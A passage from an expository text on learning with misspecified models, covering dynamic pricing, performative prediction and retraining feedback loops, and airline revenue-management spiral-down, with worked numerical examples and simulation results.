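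Heidhues and colleagues mostly support the mechanism with informal cases, such as managers who respond to a disappointing employee with closer control and duller tasks, which makes the employee perform worse. Götte and Kozakiewicz tested it in a laboratory in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (2022). Overconfident participants repeatedly took poor actions, misread the results and formed increasingly mistaken beliefs, as the theory predicts.

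### Where the learning can end

In the overconfidence model, beliefs converge with probability one under some regularity conditions, including that only one stable belief exists. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) cite earlier work in which the beliefs of other learners with a wrong model fail to converge under economically natural conditions. Nyarko gave one such example in 1991, using a special case of the monopolist's problem.

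A model can also have several equilibria, some of which would not survive a small disturbance. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) identifies the stable ones by following the learning process near each equilibrium. It uses a function that maps a current belief about productivity to the belief that best fits the resulting data, so an equilibrium is a point where the function's curve crosses the 45-degree line. The equilibrium is stable if the curve crosses from above the line to below it, because a belief slightly above or below the equilibrium then produces data that move it back.

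Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, prove that an action can be a long-run outcome only if it is optimal under every model that ties for the best fit to its results. If it is strictly better than every alternative under all those models, some starting beliefs make its probability of being the long-run outcome as close to one as desired.

Their result is stronger for a learner who believes that actions don't affect the distribution of outcomes. Every equilibrium that passes the strict test then has some chance of being the final one, whatever the starting belief. The revenue manager in the airline theorems makes this kind of assumption. The theorem concerns Bayesian learners, so it doesn't directly cover the airlines' forecasting methods, but it suggests that a good initial forecast doesn't guarantee a good final one.

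Thinking ahead doesn't create new equilibria where a learner can get stuck, at least when all the best-fitting models agree about the actions actually taken. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that under this condition, every equilibrium of a forward-looking learner is also a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

### How a straight line can find the best price

Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, prove that a seller can assume the wrong demand curve, keep refitting it and still reach the best price. The seller believes that demand is α − βp, but average sales follow some unknown curve λ(p). In each round, the seller charges a price p for a number of periods and then a slightly different price, p + δ, for the same number of periods. The seller then fits a line to that round's sales and moves to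 α/(2β), the price that would maximise revenue if the line were correct.

Leave out the noise and let δ be very small. The line through two neighbouring points on a curve has nearly the same slope as the curve, so β = −λ′(p), where λ′ is the slope of true demand. The line also passes through the observed sales, so α = λ(p) + βp. Substituting these into α/(2β) gives

next price = p/2 − λ(p)/(2λ′(p)).

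If the price stops changing, the next price equals p, and the equation rearranges to λ(p) + pλ′(p) = 0. The left-hand side is the derivative of true revenue, pλ(p), so the fixed point is the price that maximizes true revenue. Until then, the seller raises the price when true revenue is increasing at p and lowers it when true revenue is decreasing.

If true demand is 100e^(−p/2), the best price is 2, and each update changes the price from p to p/2 + 1, which halves its distance from 2. A seller who starts at 4.5 goes to 3.25, 2.63, 2.31 and 2.16. The final fitted line, 73.6 − 18.4p, predicts that nobody would buy at a price of 4, where true demand is 13.5, but it matches the height and slope of true demand at 2. The worker with the straight-line tax model succeeds for the same reason.

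The proof needs a smooth, falling demand curve with a single revenue peak inside the permitted range, and noise that rarely takes extreme values. It also requires

½ λ(p)|λ″(p)| / λ′(p)² < 1

at every permitted price, where λ″ measures the curvature of demand. This makes each update reduce the distance to the best price. Linear and exponential curves always satisfy the condition, and so do the S-shaped logit curves common in models of customer choice, as long as no permitted price leads more than three quarters of customers to buy.

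The gap δ between the two test prices has to shrink over time, or the fitted line's slope would remain an average over the part of the demand curve between them. But the seller estimates the slope by dividing a noisy difference in sales by δ, so the estimate gets noisier as δ shrinks. The rounds therefore have to become long enough for the noise to average out faster than δ falls. With suitable choices of δ and round length, the total revenue lost over T periods grows no faster than (log T)²√T, so the average loss per period goes to zero. In general, no method can guarantee slower growth than order √T, even when demand is linear and the seller knows it.

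Besbes and Zeevi also simulated a version of the method that keeps all past data. In the lower-noise runs, it earned 92 to 97 per cent of the best possible revenue over 1,000 periods when true demand was exponential or logit, and 91 to 95 per cent when it was linear.

The result does not hold if the model has only one adjustable parameter. Suppose the seller facing demand of 100e^(−p/2) fixes the intercept at 100, which is the correct demand at a price of zero, and estimates only the slope. The price settles at 1.39. The line correctly predicts sales of 50 at that price, but revenue is 69.3 instead of the maximum of 73.6. Besbes and Zeevi describe this as a form of spiral-down. With other demand curves, the price swings back and forth forever, and the seller might wrongly conclude that the market keeps changing.

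Fitting to old data can also lead sellers to a worse price. In simulations with an exponential curve whose best price was again 2, sellers who started at 4.5 and fitted the line to all past sales most often ended up near 2.75, even after 10,000 periods. Sales at the early high prices kept the line's slope away from the curve's slope at 2. Revenue at 2.75 is about 5.5 per cent below the maximum. Sellers who used only the latest round's data ended up around 2 wherever they started.

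The seat controllers in the airline theorems have neither the flexible model nor the deliberate tests. On the sixty-seat flight, a manager who alternated between protecting 50 and 51 seats would have earned 17,000 at 50 and 17,300 at 51, enough of a difference to show that the protection level should go up.

### When a correct model stalls

A seller whose model has the right form can also get stuck if the price stops varying, which economists call incomplete learning. Suppose true demand at price p is 100 − 10p, and the seller correctly assumes a straight line. The best price is 5, for revenue of 250. But a few unlucky early sales lead the seller to estimate demand as 60 − 4.29p, so the seller charges 7 and expects to sell about 30. True demand at 7 is also 30, so sales keep matching the estimate, and the seller keeps charging 7, for revenue of 210.

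Lai and Robbins proved in 1982 that repeated least-squares estimation can fail in this way with positive probability. As the decisions settle, new observations cluster at one point and add almost no information about the slope, so the slope estimate continues to depend on noise in the earliest data. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a simpler problem, in which the seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. If the seller reaches a price at which both curves predict the same sales, sales at that price will not reveal which curve is right, however many customers there are.

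Den Boer and Zwart's 2014 remedy is to keep the variance of past prices high enough to reveal the slope. Keskin and Zeevi proved in 2018 that estimates can converge to an uninformative fixed point, but that limiting how much old data the learner uses can improve accuracy without forced experiments.

In the example, a trial at a price of 8 would expose the mistake, since the seller would expect 25.7 sales but get only 20. Enough such trials lead to the true demand curve if the seller's model is correct, but they may not be enough if the model is wrong, as Dai and colleagues found for their two-price seller.

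### Random price shocks

Besbes and Zeevi's method compares two prices on the same demand curve. Many shops can't do this, because demand changes every week with the season, the weather and the products on display. Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2019), in *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification*, consider a seller who observes such features, x, before setting each price, p. True demand is bp + f(x) plus noise, where b is negative. The seller correctly models demand as linear in price but wrongly assumes that f is linear too.

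This error in f also biases the estimate of b. Suppose the model underestimates demand before Christmas but still recommends higher prices then. High prices will coincide with unexpectedly high sales, so an ordinary regression will underestimate how much higher prices reduce sales. The seller will then charge too much. More data from the same pricing rule would not correct the estimate, because it would contain the same coincidence.

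The remedy is to add a random shock Δ to the recommended price g, up or down by the same amount with equal probability. The seller then estimates b from the shocks alone:

estimate of b = Σ(Δ × sales) / ΣΔ².

Sales equal b(g + Δ) + f(x) plus noise. Because Δ is random, it is uncorrelated with the recommended price, the features and the noise. When the seller multiplies sales by Δ and averages, only b times the average of Δ² remains, however wrong the model of f is. Econometricians call a variable used this way an instrument.

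The shocks cost money, so the seller shrinks them in proportion to t^(−1/4), where t is the number of periods so far. A shock of size δ around the price the seller should charge costs |b|δ² on average, so the cost in period t is proportional to 1/√t and the total over T periods is proportional to √T. Nambiar and colleagues prove that the seller's total loss, including the cost of estimation errors, also grows in proportion to √T, and that no pricing method can achieve a slower growth rate.

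The benchmark for this loss is the best linear model, not true demand. If f is curved, even the best linear model recommends the wrong price for some values of x, and the shortfall from the true optimum can grow in proportion to T. Random shocks give the correct value of b but don't fix the errors in the rest of the model.

In one simulation, the true value of b was −0.90, and after 5,000 periods the new method's estimate averaged −0.91. A seller who added no random shocks to the price ended with an estimate of −0.50, the weakest price effect the simulation allowed. A seller who used the same kind of shocks but ran an ordinary regression on the full price also ended at −0.50, so random variation may not help unless the estimation method separates it from the rest of the price.

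Nambiar and colleagues also analyzed three years of sales data from a chain of department stores. Using ordinary regression, they estimated that price had almost no effect on sales in three of four product groups, and that higher prices increased sales in the fourth. When they used prices in other districts as an instrument, the estimated effects were clearly negative in all four. They suspect that unrecorded qualities of the products caused the distortion, so these records don't isolate the effect of a wrong model.

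They then built a demand model from the data and simulated 35 weeks of pricing. The method with random shocks earned 7 to 20 per cent more than the one without them, and 3 to 20 per cent more than the one that combined shocks with ordinary regression. No real customer faced these prices, and simulated demand changed linearly with price, as the method assumes.

Random variation can also mislead when people respond differently to a surprise and to a policy they expect. Thomas Sargent's 1999 account of American inflation includes an early case, which Esponda and Pouzo restate in their framework. A government believes in a fixed Phillips curve, in which higher inflation reduces unemployment, but only inflation that the public did not expect has this effect. Suppose unemployment averages 5 per cent when the public forecasts inflation correctly, and each point of surprise inflation lowers it by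 half a point. The government estimates that slope accurately from chance movements in inflation, but mistakes it for the effect of its policy. If it dislikes inflation and unemployment equally, it settles on inflation of 2.5 per cent. The public expects that rate, so unemployment stays at 5 per cent. The government's fitted curve predicts this outcome correctly, but it also predicts that unemployment would rise to 6.25 per cent if inflation fell to zero. Unemployment would actually stay at 5 per cent once the public expected zero inflation.

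## Proofs about retraining when the model changes the data

The government Sargent described kept fitting a curve to figures that its own policy had shaped. Economists usually analyse such cases one at a time, each with its own account of how people respond. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proposed a framework for machine learning that covers any response. It needs only a rule that gives the data that would result from using each possible model. Researchers can then ask when retraining stops changing the model and how good the final model is.

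### Stable models and optimal models

The symbol θ denotes a model's parameters, such as the weights in a credit score. The distribution map D maps each θ to the distribution D(θ) of the data that the organisation collects after deploying that model. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. With a different model, the bank would have charged different rates and recorded different defaults. The function G(ℓ, x) that Kleywegt and colleagues use for the airline is also a distribution map, since it gives the distribution of the high-fare count at each protection level ℓ.

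A loss function L(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on an observation z. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = E[L(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The model appears twice in this formula, because changing it changes both the predictions and the data. A model θ is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model's risk is measured on the data that model would produce. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on data from D(θ), the distribution that θ itself produces. Retraining on the latest data leaves a stable model unchanged if no other model fits those data equally well.

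Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that neither stability nor optimality implies the other. An organisation can check stability by deploying a model, refitting it on the new data and seeing whether the fit improves. To check optimality, it would need to know what data every other model would have produced. The basic framework also assumes that a model produces the same data whether the organisation deploys it first or after twenty others.

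Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss has a feature X, either 1 or −1. The forecaster announces a probability of heads of 1/2 + θX, and the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The loss is the squared error.

Let μ be 0.25 and ε be 0.2. If the forecast did not influence the tosses, the best θ would be 0.25. But when the forecaster deploys 0.25, tosses with X = 1 land heads 80 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 75. Repeated refitting gives 0.30, 0.31 and 0.312, approaching the only stable point, μ/(1 − ε) = 0.3125. The performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.417.

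| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when X = 1 | True frequency | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 0.25 | 75% | 80% | 0.163 |
| Stable | 0.3125 | 81.25% | 81.25% | 0.152 |
| Optimal | 0.417 | 91.7% | 83.3% | 0.146 |

The optimal forecast is too high by eight percentage points, but it has the lowest loss because it pushes the coin towards heads and so makes the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting the existing data better. Moving from the stable θ to the optimal one raises the loss on the old data from 0.152 to 0.163, and the change in the coin then lowers the loss to 0.146. An analyst who tested the optimal model on old records would therefore reject it. If the forecaster deployed it anyway and then retrained, the next fit would be 0.333, most of the way back to the stable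 point.

Steering people toward predictable outcomes is not always desirable. If a bank cared only about accurate default forecasts, it could improve them by charging risky borrowers so much interest that nearly all of them default.

### Why retraining settles when influence is weak

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if three quantities are in the right proportion. Sensitivity is the most that the data distribution can move for each unit of change in θ. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. In their credit-scoring simulation, for instance, loan applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines in proportion to the weight the bank's model gives them. Smoothness is the most that the slope of the loss, at a given model, can change for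 each unit of change in the data. Strong convexity is the least curvature of the loss as θ varies. If

ρ = sensitivity × smoothness / strong convexity

is below 1, there is exactly one stable model. Retraining converges to it from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by ρ or less.

To see why, imagine two banks with identical customers and models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most sensitivity × d, so the slopes of their average losses at any given model differ by at most smoothness × sensitivity × d. Each bank then refits. The first bank's slope is zero at its new model, so the second bank's slope there is at most that amount. The second bank's slope grows by at least the strong convexity for every unit of distance from its own new model, so the two new models are at most ρd apart. If ρ is below 1, the banks' models move closer with every refit.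 If one bank starts at the stable model, it stays there and the other approaches it.

In the coin example, each refit removes four fifths of the remaining distance. If each round instead multiplies the distance by 0.5, seven rounds remove 99 per cent of it. With a factor of 0.99, that takes about 460 rounds.

This version of the theorem assumes enough data to find the exact best fit each time. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining on limited data gets close to the stable model and stays close, but the proof requires ρ to be below one half and the number of observations to grow exponentially with the dimension of the data.

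Retraining can fail if any of the three conditions does not hold. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and deploying θ makes y equal to 0.001θ. If θ is positive, then y is positive and the best refit is −1. That makes y negative, so the next refit is 1, and the model alternates between −1 and 1 forever. The model barely influences the data, but the loss has no curvature, so a tiny change in the data can move the best fit from one end of the range to the other. If the data stayed fixed, as in ordinary machine learning, a convex loss without strong curvature would not cause this problem.

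### Converging on the worst model

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models can be no further apart than 2 × sensitivity / strong convexity, multiplied by the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this bound can be too loose to show that a stable model is anywhere near optimal, and that retraining can converge to the worst model available.

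In a one-parameter version of their example, θ lies between −10 and 10, deploying θ makes every observation z equal to 0.8θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Smoothness and strong convexity are both 1, so ρ is 0.8 and retraining converges. Reversing the sign of the loss gives θz − θ²/2, which can be read as the profit of a bus company that runs θ buses and takes z in fares per bus. More people rely on the buses when they are frequent, so z rises with θ. The company treats z as fixed and therefore sets θ equal to the latest z.

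| Round | Buses | Profit expected from the last round's fares | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 30 |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 20.5 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 5.12 | 13.1 | 7.9 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company starts with the most profitable number of buses. In each round, judging by the latest fares, a cut would raise profit slightly, but each cut lowers it by 36 per cent. Actual profit is 0.3θ², so the only stable choice, running no buses, is also the least profitable. The gap between the best profit and the profit after retraining has no upper limit. If the company could run up to 100 buses, the best profit would be 3,000 and retraining would still end at zero.

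In this example, zero is the best choice when ρ is below one half and the worst when ρ is above it. Miller and colleagues find the same threshold more generally. They assume that the data from a model between two others give any model a loss no higher than a matching mixture of the two models' data would. Performative risk is then convex whenever ρ is at most one half, so any local minimum is also a global one. An organisation can therefore find the optimal model by deploying slightly different models and moving towards the better ones. For some cases, Miller and colleagues also propose a faster method, which first estimates the distribution map and then picks the best model according to that estimate. Both methods require the organisation to observe how the data change when the model changes.

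### When no single model is stable

Many organisations act only when a prediction crosses a cut-off, so a small change in the model can cause a large change in the data. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a forecaster picks a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least one half and 1 otherwise. This would happen at a hospital that treated a group of patients whenever their predicted risk reached one half, if the treatment always worked. A forecast of 1 leads to treatment and an outcome of 0, so the refitted forecast is 0. The hospital then treats nobody, everyone falls ill, and the next forecast is 1. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and every forecast is as wrong as possible. The optimal forecast is one half, with a squared error of 1/4, but it isn't stable either, because retraining on the data it produces gives a forecast of 0.

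A stable model exists if the sensitivity is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters lie in a closed and bounded region. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one becomes PPAD-complete when ρ is only slightly above 1. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which computer scientists doubt that a fast algorithm exists.

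The proof turns other hard problems into retraining problems. If the loss is half the squared distance between the parameters θ and a data point z, refitting returns the average of the data that θ produces, written g(θ). A model is stable if g(θ) = θ, so a fast method for finding stable models would also quickly find fixed points of other functions. The problem remains hard even if g is a linear function plus a constant and every parameter lies between 0 and 1.

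These are worst cases with many parameters. With one parameter, an analyst can find a stable point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. If a rough answer is good enough, the hardness result applies only when ρ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin. An analyst could force ρ below 1 by adding a penalty that increases the curvature of the loss, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can remove the equilibria that mattered.

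### Choosing among models at random

An organisation can avoid both problems by deploying a random mixture of models. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the pooled data the mixture produces. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, without assuming anything about how people respond, that an organisation can reach a stable mixture to any desired precision.

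The proof uses a no-regret learner, an algorithm that updates its model after every observation. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight, and the regret divided by T is guaranteed to go to zero as T grows. This guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. It therefore also covers people who react to a model, because they can't make the data any harder for the learner than such an opponent could. As a result, a mixture that gives equal weight to all T models is stable to within regret/T. The sampling noise cancels on average because each observation is a fresh draw from the distribution that the current model produces.

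In the hospital example, refitting the forecast to the average of all past outcomes, instead of the latest one, is enough to make the forecasts approach one half. After a first forecast of 1, they are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. About half of the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so no fixed forecast could have a squared error much below 1/4 on the pooled data, and the error of these forecasts approaches 1/4. Here the mixture also approaches the optimal forecast. On the sixty-seat flight, by contrast, refitting to the whole record only delayed the fall.

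Random choice may give two identical patients different predictions. The method can also require many models. With a convex loss and ordinary gradient descent, the guaranteed gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of deployments, so reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as many deployments. That is a serious obstacle for a platform that collects hundreds of thousands of observations a day but releases a new model only a few dozen times a year.

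Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give an algorithm that needs far fewer deployments. It uses the data from each deployment to rule out some of the possible models, then calculates how much weight each deployed model should get in a final mixture. For a model with d parameters, the number of deployments is roughly proportional to d × log(1/gap), so the same tenfold improvement only doubles that number. They prove that no algorithm can do much better when the required precision is high. If ρ is at most 1, the organisation doesn't need to randomise, because the average of the models in the mixture is itself stable.

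Both algorithms rely on a convex loss. If the loss is lower for forecasts farther from the outcome, even an approximately stable mixture may not exist. With a convex loss, the organisation can make the gap as small as it likes, but it may not be able to make it exactly zero.

Farina and Perdomo argue that their results explain why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. That is true of loops like the hospital's, in which each retraining changes the data and makes another retraining necessary. The results don't help the bus company, whose losses come from a model that has settled at a stable point. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can have the highest performative risk, and they leave open the question of when a stable solution is also optimal.

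### What retraining keeps when influence is strong

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyzes the case where a model affects the outcome more than anything else does. For example, a video platform might predict how long visitors will watch each video and prominently display those with high predictions. Suppose the average watch time is αf* + βf, where f* is the video's quality, f is the current prediction, and α and β are the strengths of their respective influences. Hardt calls f* a stable signal because it doesn't depend on the model.

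The platform refits by minimising squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. Analysts call such a penalty regularisation and normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise. For each video, the best refit is the average watch time divided by 1 + δ, so

f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ).

The fixed point is αf*/(1 + δ − β), and each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by β/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges from every starting point only if |β| < 1 + δ. The results below are for a video whose quality contributes 10 minutes (αf* = 10) and a starting prediction of zero.

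| β | δ | Predictions in rounds 1 to 4 | Limit | Watch time at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5, 6.3, 6.6, 6.6 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.3 | none | none |
| 1.5 | 1 | 5, 8.8, 11.6, 13.7 | 20 | 40 |

With β = 0.5 and no penalty, the prediction converges to the actual watch time of 20 minutes, but half of that time comes from the video's prominence. With β = 1.5 and no penalty, predictions grow without bound. The recursion still has a fixed point, at −20 minutes, but retraining moves away from it. With β still at 1.5, a regularisation penalty of δ = 1 makes retraining converge to 20 minutes, which is again twice what quality contributes but only half of the actual watch time, because the penalty shrinks every prediction below the observed average.

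Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the videos but not the absolute numbers. A video with half the quality of another gets half the prediction, however inflated both predictions are. The ranking may be all a platform needs to order its page. The result assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give every video its own prediction, and the same β for all videos.

Under Hardt's formula for the case where β varies, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose quality contributes 10 minutes for one video and 8 for another, but β is 0.5 for the first and 0.7 for the second. Without a penalty, their predictions converge to 20 and 26.7, so the worse video ranks higher. With a penalty of δ = 1, they converge to 6.7 and 6.2, which restores the right order. A larger penalty reduces the effect of differences in β.

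A platform can also measure β by comparing how far the prediction moves in successive refits. In the last row of the table, the prediction goes from 0 to 5 and then to 8.75. The second step is 0.75 times the first, and multiplying that ratio by 1 + δ gives β = 1.5. The platform can then work out that quality contributes 10 minutes. This method takes only two refits, but it fails if viewers' habits change in the meantime for other reasons.

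The same recursion helps explain why some airline flights lose so much more than others. On the sixty-seat flight with 50 flexible customers, if the manager protects as many seats as the latest high-fare count, β is 1 and the constant term is −10, so the protection level falls by 10 each time until it reaches zero. On Eijken's mixed flight, β is one half and the 25 customers who always buy the high fare provide a stable signal, so the level stopped partway down. Regularisation would have made the fall on the sixty-seat flight faster, because it pulls forecasts towards zero.

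### The most accurate forecast can earn the least

On the sixty-seat flight, a stable forecast can be bad for the airline even though it is perfect as a forecast. Suppose the manager forecasts high-fare demand as a single number, reserves that many seats for high-fare passengers, and judges the forecast by its squared error.

| Forecast and seats protected | High-fare count | Squared error | Revenue |
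|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 40 | 30 | 100 | 14,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 5,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

For this flight, a forecast of zero is the only stable one. It is also performatively optimal, since no other forecast has an error of zero on its own data, yet no forecast earns less. The bus company's stable choice was the worst by the company's own measure, profit, so comparing performative risks would have revealed the problem. On this flight, the same comparison would favor zero, because the risk is forecast error rather than lost earnings.

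The error also doesn't track revenue during the decline. It stays at 100 while revenue falls by three quarters, then drops to zero without any increase in revenue. A forecast of 50 would describe the customers correctly, since all 50 would pay the high fare if they had to. But given that forecast, Littlewood's rule would protect 50 seats for the high fare and leave ten on sale at the low fare. Ten customers would buy those, so the manager would count only 40 high-fare customers.

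*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that a forecaster can always find predictions that are right on average, both overall and within many groups at once, however the predictions affect outcomes. This often takes no more data than ordinary forecasting. The forecaster may have to randomise, and the predictions may still be the worst available. Suppose an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening if the forecast is 50 per cent, and is certain to happen if the forecast is 100 per cent. Both forecasts are right on average, but the first has an average squared error of 1/4 and the second has none.

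Could the airline solve the problem by making revenue the objective instead of accuracy? The framework allows this, since the loss can be any quantity that the organisation wants to reduce, including lost revenue. But Littlewood's rule already maximises revenue for a given record of demand. If the latest count is X, the rule assumes that revenue from protecting ℓ seats will be

100 × (60 − ℓ) + 400 × min(ℓ, X),

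which is highest at ℓ = X. The only protection level that equals the count it produces is zero. A manager who maximises revenue on the latest records therefore ends up in the same place as one who minimises forecast error.

The manager can reach the best level of 60 only by making revenue the objective and accounting for how each protection level affects what customers buy. Neither convergence nor an accurate forecast shows that the airline has done both.

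## Simulated airline markets and the repairs tested in them

Airline researchers have tried to build that missing effect into airlines' existing seat-control systems. They tested most of the changes in simulated markets, where they can compare an old system and a new one on the same kinds of customers. Boyd, Kambour and Tama's 2001 simulation had already shown the spiral. Much of the later work used the Passenger Origin-Destination Simulator, or PODS, which Craig Hopperstad developed at Boeing. A research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses it with funding from large airlines.

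### How the simulator works

In the simulation Belobaba (2004) describes in *Research Highlights*, each airline forecasts demand from bookings on earlier flights and limits how many seats it will sell at each fare. Passengers choose among the fares and airlines still available, and their bookings are added to the data for the next forecast. *Optimization of mixed fare structures*, by Fiig, Isler and colleagues, points out that these bookings are the airline system's only information about the passengers. Any spiral that appears comes from the forecasting method and the passengers' choices, because nobody programs one into the simulator.

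The simulator gives each passenger a random maximum price. Belobaba (2006), in *Pricing Challenges*, gives the formula, which amounts to saying that the share of passengers willing to pay at least f is

2^(−(f/b − 1)/(m − 1)),

where b is a base fare that everybody will pay and m is the multiple of it that half of them will pay. If b is 100 dollars and m is 3, half will pay 300 and a quarter will pay 500. Business travellers have a higher base fare than leisure travellers.

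Simulated passengers rule out any fare above their maximum, add a cost to each remaining fare for its restrictions, and choose the lowest total. Suppose a business traveller would pay 200 dollars to avoid staying over a Saturday night. She prefers an unrestricted ticket at 350 dollars to a 200-dollar ticket that requires the stay, because the stay raises the second ticket's total to 400. If the airline drops the Saturday-night rule, she buys the 200-dollar ticket, or pays 350 if that fare is closed. Sell-up, which is buying a higher fare because a lower one is closed, therefore results from the passenger's choice, and the researchers don't set its rate directly.

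Researchers set the costs that determine how simulated travellers rank fares. Belobaba's group tuned these costs so that the average business traveller ranks the full fare first and the average leisure traveller ranks the cheapest fare first. The simulator can show how a forecasting method performs with such customers, but the size of any gain or loss depends on these settings.

### Removing the restrictions

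In one set of runs, two airlines competed in a single market with six fares from $125 to $425. Both used standard forecasts and EMSRb, Belobaba's extension of Littlewood's rule to more than two fares. Belobaba started with fully restricted tickets and tested four simplifications separately, leaving the fares unchanged.

| Restrictions removed | Loss of revenue |
|---|---|
| Advance purchase only | 0.5% |
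| Saturday-night stay only | 16.8% |
| Everything except advance purchase | 29.6% |
| Everything | 45% |

Dropping the advance-purchase rules cost little because the Saturday-night rule and the fees still deterred business travellers from buying cheap tickets. Without that rule and those fees, the advance-purchase rules mattered much more, since nothing else stopped late bookers from buying the lowest fares.

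Belobaba also ran each market without seat control, selling seats to whoever asked first. Seat control raised revenue by 6.7 to 11.8 per cent as long as some restrictions remained, but by only 0.1 per cent once they were all gone, because the forecasts then led the airline to protect very few seats usefully. This small gain is more direct evidence of spiral-down than the 45 per cent loss, which has other causes too.

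However, a large gain over no control doesn't show that a system is working well. Dar (2006), in *Modelling the Performance of Revenue Management Systems in Different Competitive Environments*, simulated a network with simplified fares. Seat control there earned about 19 per cent more than selling seats first come, first served, compared with 6 per cent more under the older fares, but the network's total revenue was still about 16 per cent lower than under the older fares. With fewer restrictions to separate customers, even a poor limit on cheap seats adds more revenue.

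Dar also found that the same mistaken assumption can push forecasts in opposite directions. Systems that forecast demand for each flight underestimated demand for expensive tickets and sold too many cheap ones. Systems that forecast demand for each complete journey, including connections, overestimated it and turned away too many low-fare customers.

### How much of the loss is spiral-down

Fare restrictions earn money by getting higher fares from passengers who are willing to pay them. An airline that drops the restrictions loses some of that money, however good its seat control is. An example from Fiig and colleagues lets us calculate the loss. A flight has 100 seats and 140 potential passengers, and the airline knows exactly how many of them would pay each fare.

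| Lowest fare on sale | Passengers willing to pay it | Revenue with effective restrictions | Revenue without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 31.2 | 37,486 | 37,486 |
| 1,000 | 42.1 | 48,415 | 42,167 |
| 800 | 56.9 | 60,217 | 45,536 |
| 600 | 76.8 | 72,165 | 46,100 |
| 400 | 103.7 | 82,918 | 41,486 |
| 200 | 140.0 | 90,175 | 28,000 |

These revenues ignore the limit of 100 seats. With effective restrictions, the airline can fill its 100 seats from the top fare downwards and earn about 81,400. Without them, everybody buys the cheapest fare on sale, and the most the airline can earn is 46,100, by selling nothing below 600. That is a loss of 43 per cent, even though the airline has made no mistake. If it also leaves the 200 fare open, it fills the plane but earns only 20,000. Bad seat control causes only this second loss, which is 26,100 of the total 61,400.

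Simplified fares were often also lower. In a 2004 simulation, Belobaba cut the top fare from 625 to 450 dollars and removed the Saturday-night rule from all but the cheapest ticket. Revenue fell by 15 per cent. About 20 passengers per flight had been paying the top fare, and charging them 175 dollars less each would alone reduce revenue by about 5.5 per cent, more than a third of the fall.

A fairer test keeps the fares and customers the same and changes only the airline's system. The trials of the repairs do this.

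### Repairing the forecast

Hopperstad and Belobaba's *Q-forecasting*, named after Q, a common code for the lowest fare class, is for fares that differ only in price. It divides past bookings by the sell-up rate to estimate how many bookings the airline would have received at the lowest fare. On the flight above, 56.9 of the 140 passengers would pay 800, a sell-up rate of about 41 per cent. If 800 was the lowest fare on sale, the airline records 56.9 bookings, divides by about 0.41 and gets 140. If 600 was the lowest, it records 76.8, divides by about 0.55 and also gets 140. The airline then multiplies 140 by the sell-up rate for each fare to forecast demand at that fare.

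The forecast is the same whichever fare was on sale, so the airline's earlier decisions no longer distort it. A standard system would have recorded no demand at the 800 fare on the second flight, although 56.9 of those passengers would have paid it.

Most airlines sell tickets that differ in more than price, so *hybrid forecasting*, which Boyd and Kallesen proposed in 2004, splits demand in two. Price-oriented passengers take the cheapest fare on sale, and the airline forecasts their demand with Q-forecasting. Product-oriented passengers choose a more expensive ticket for its conditions, such as the right to a refund, even when a cheaper one is on sale. Their bookings reflect what they want, so the airline can forecast their demand class by class as before, then add the two forecasts together.

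### Adjusting the fares

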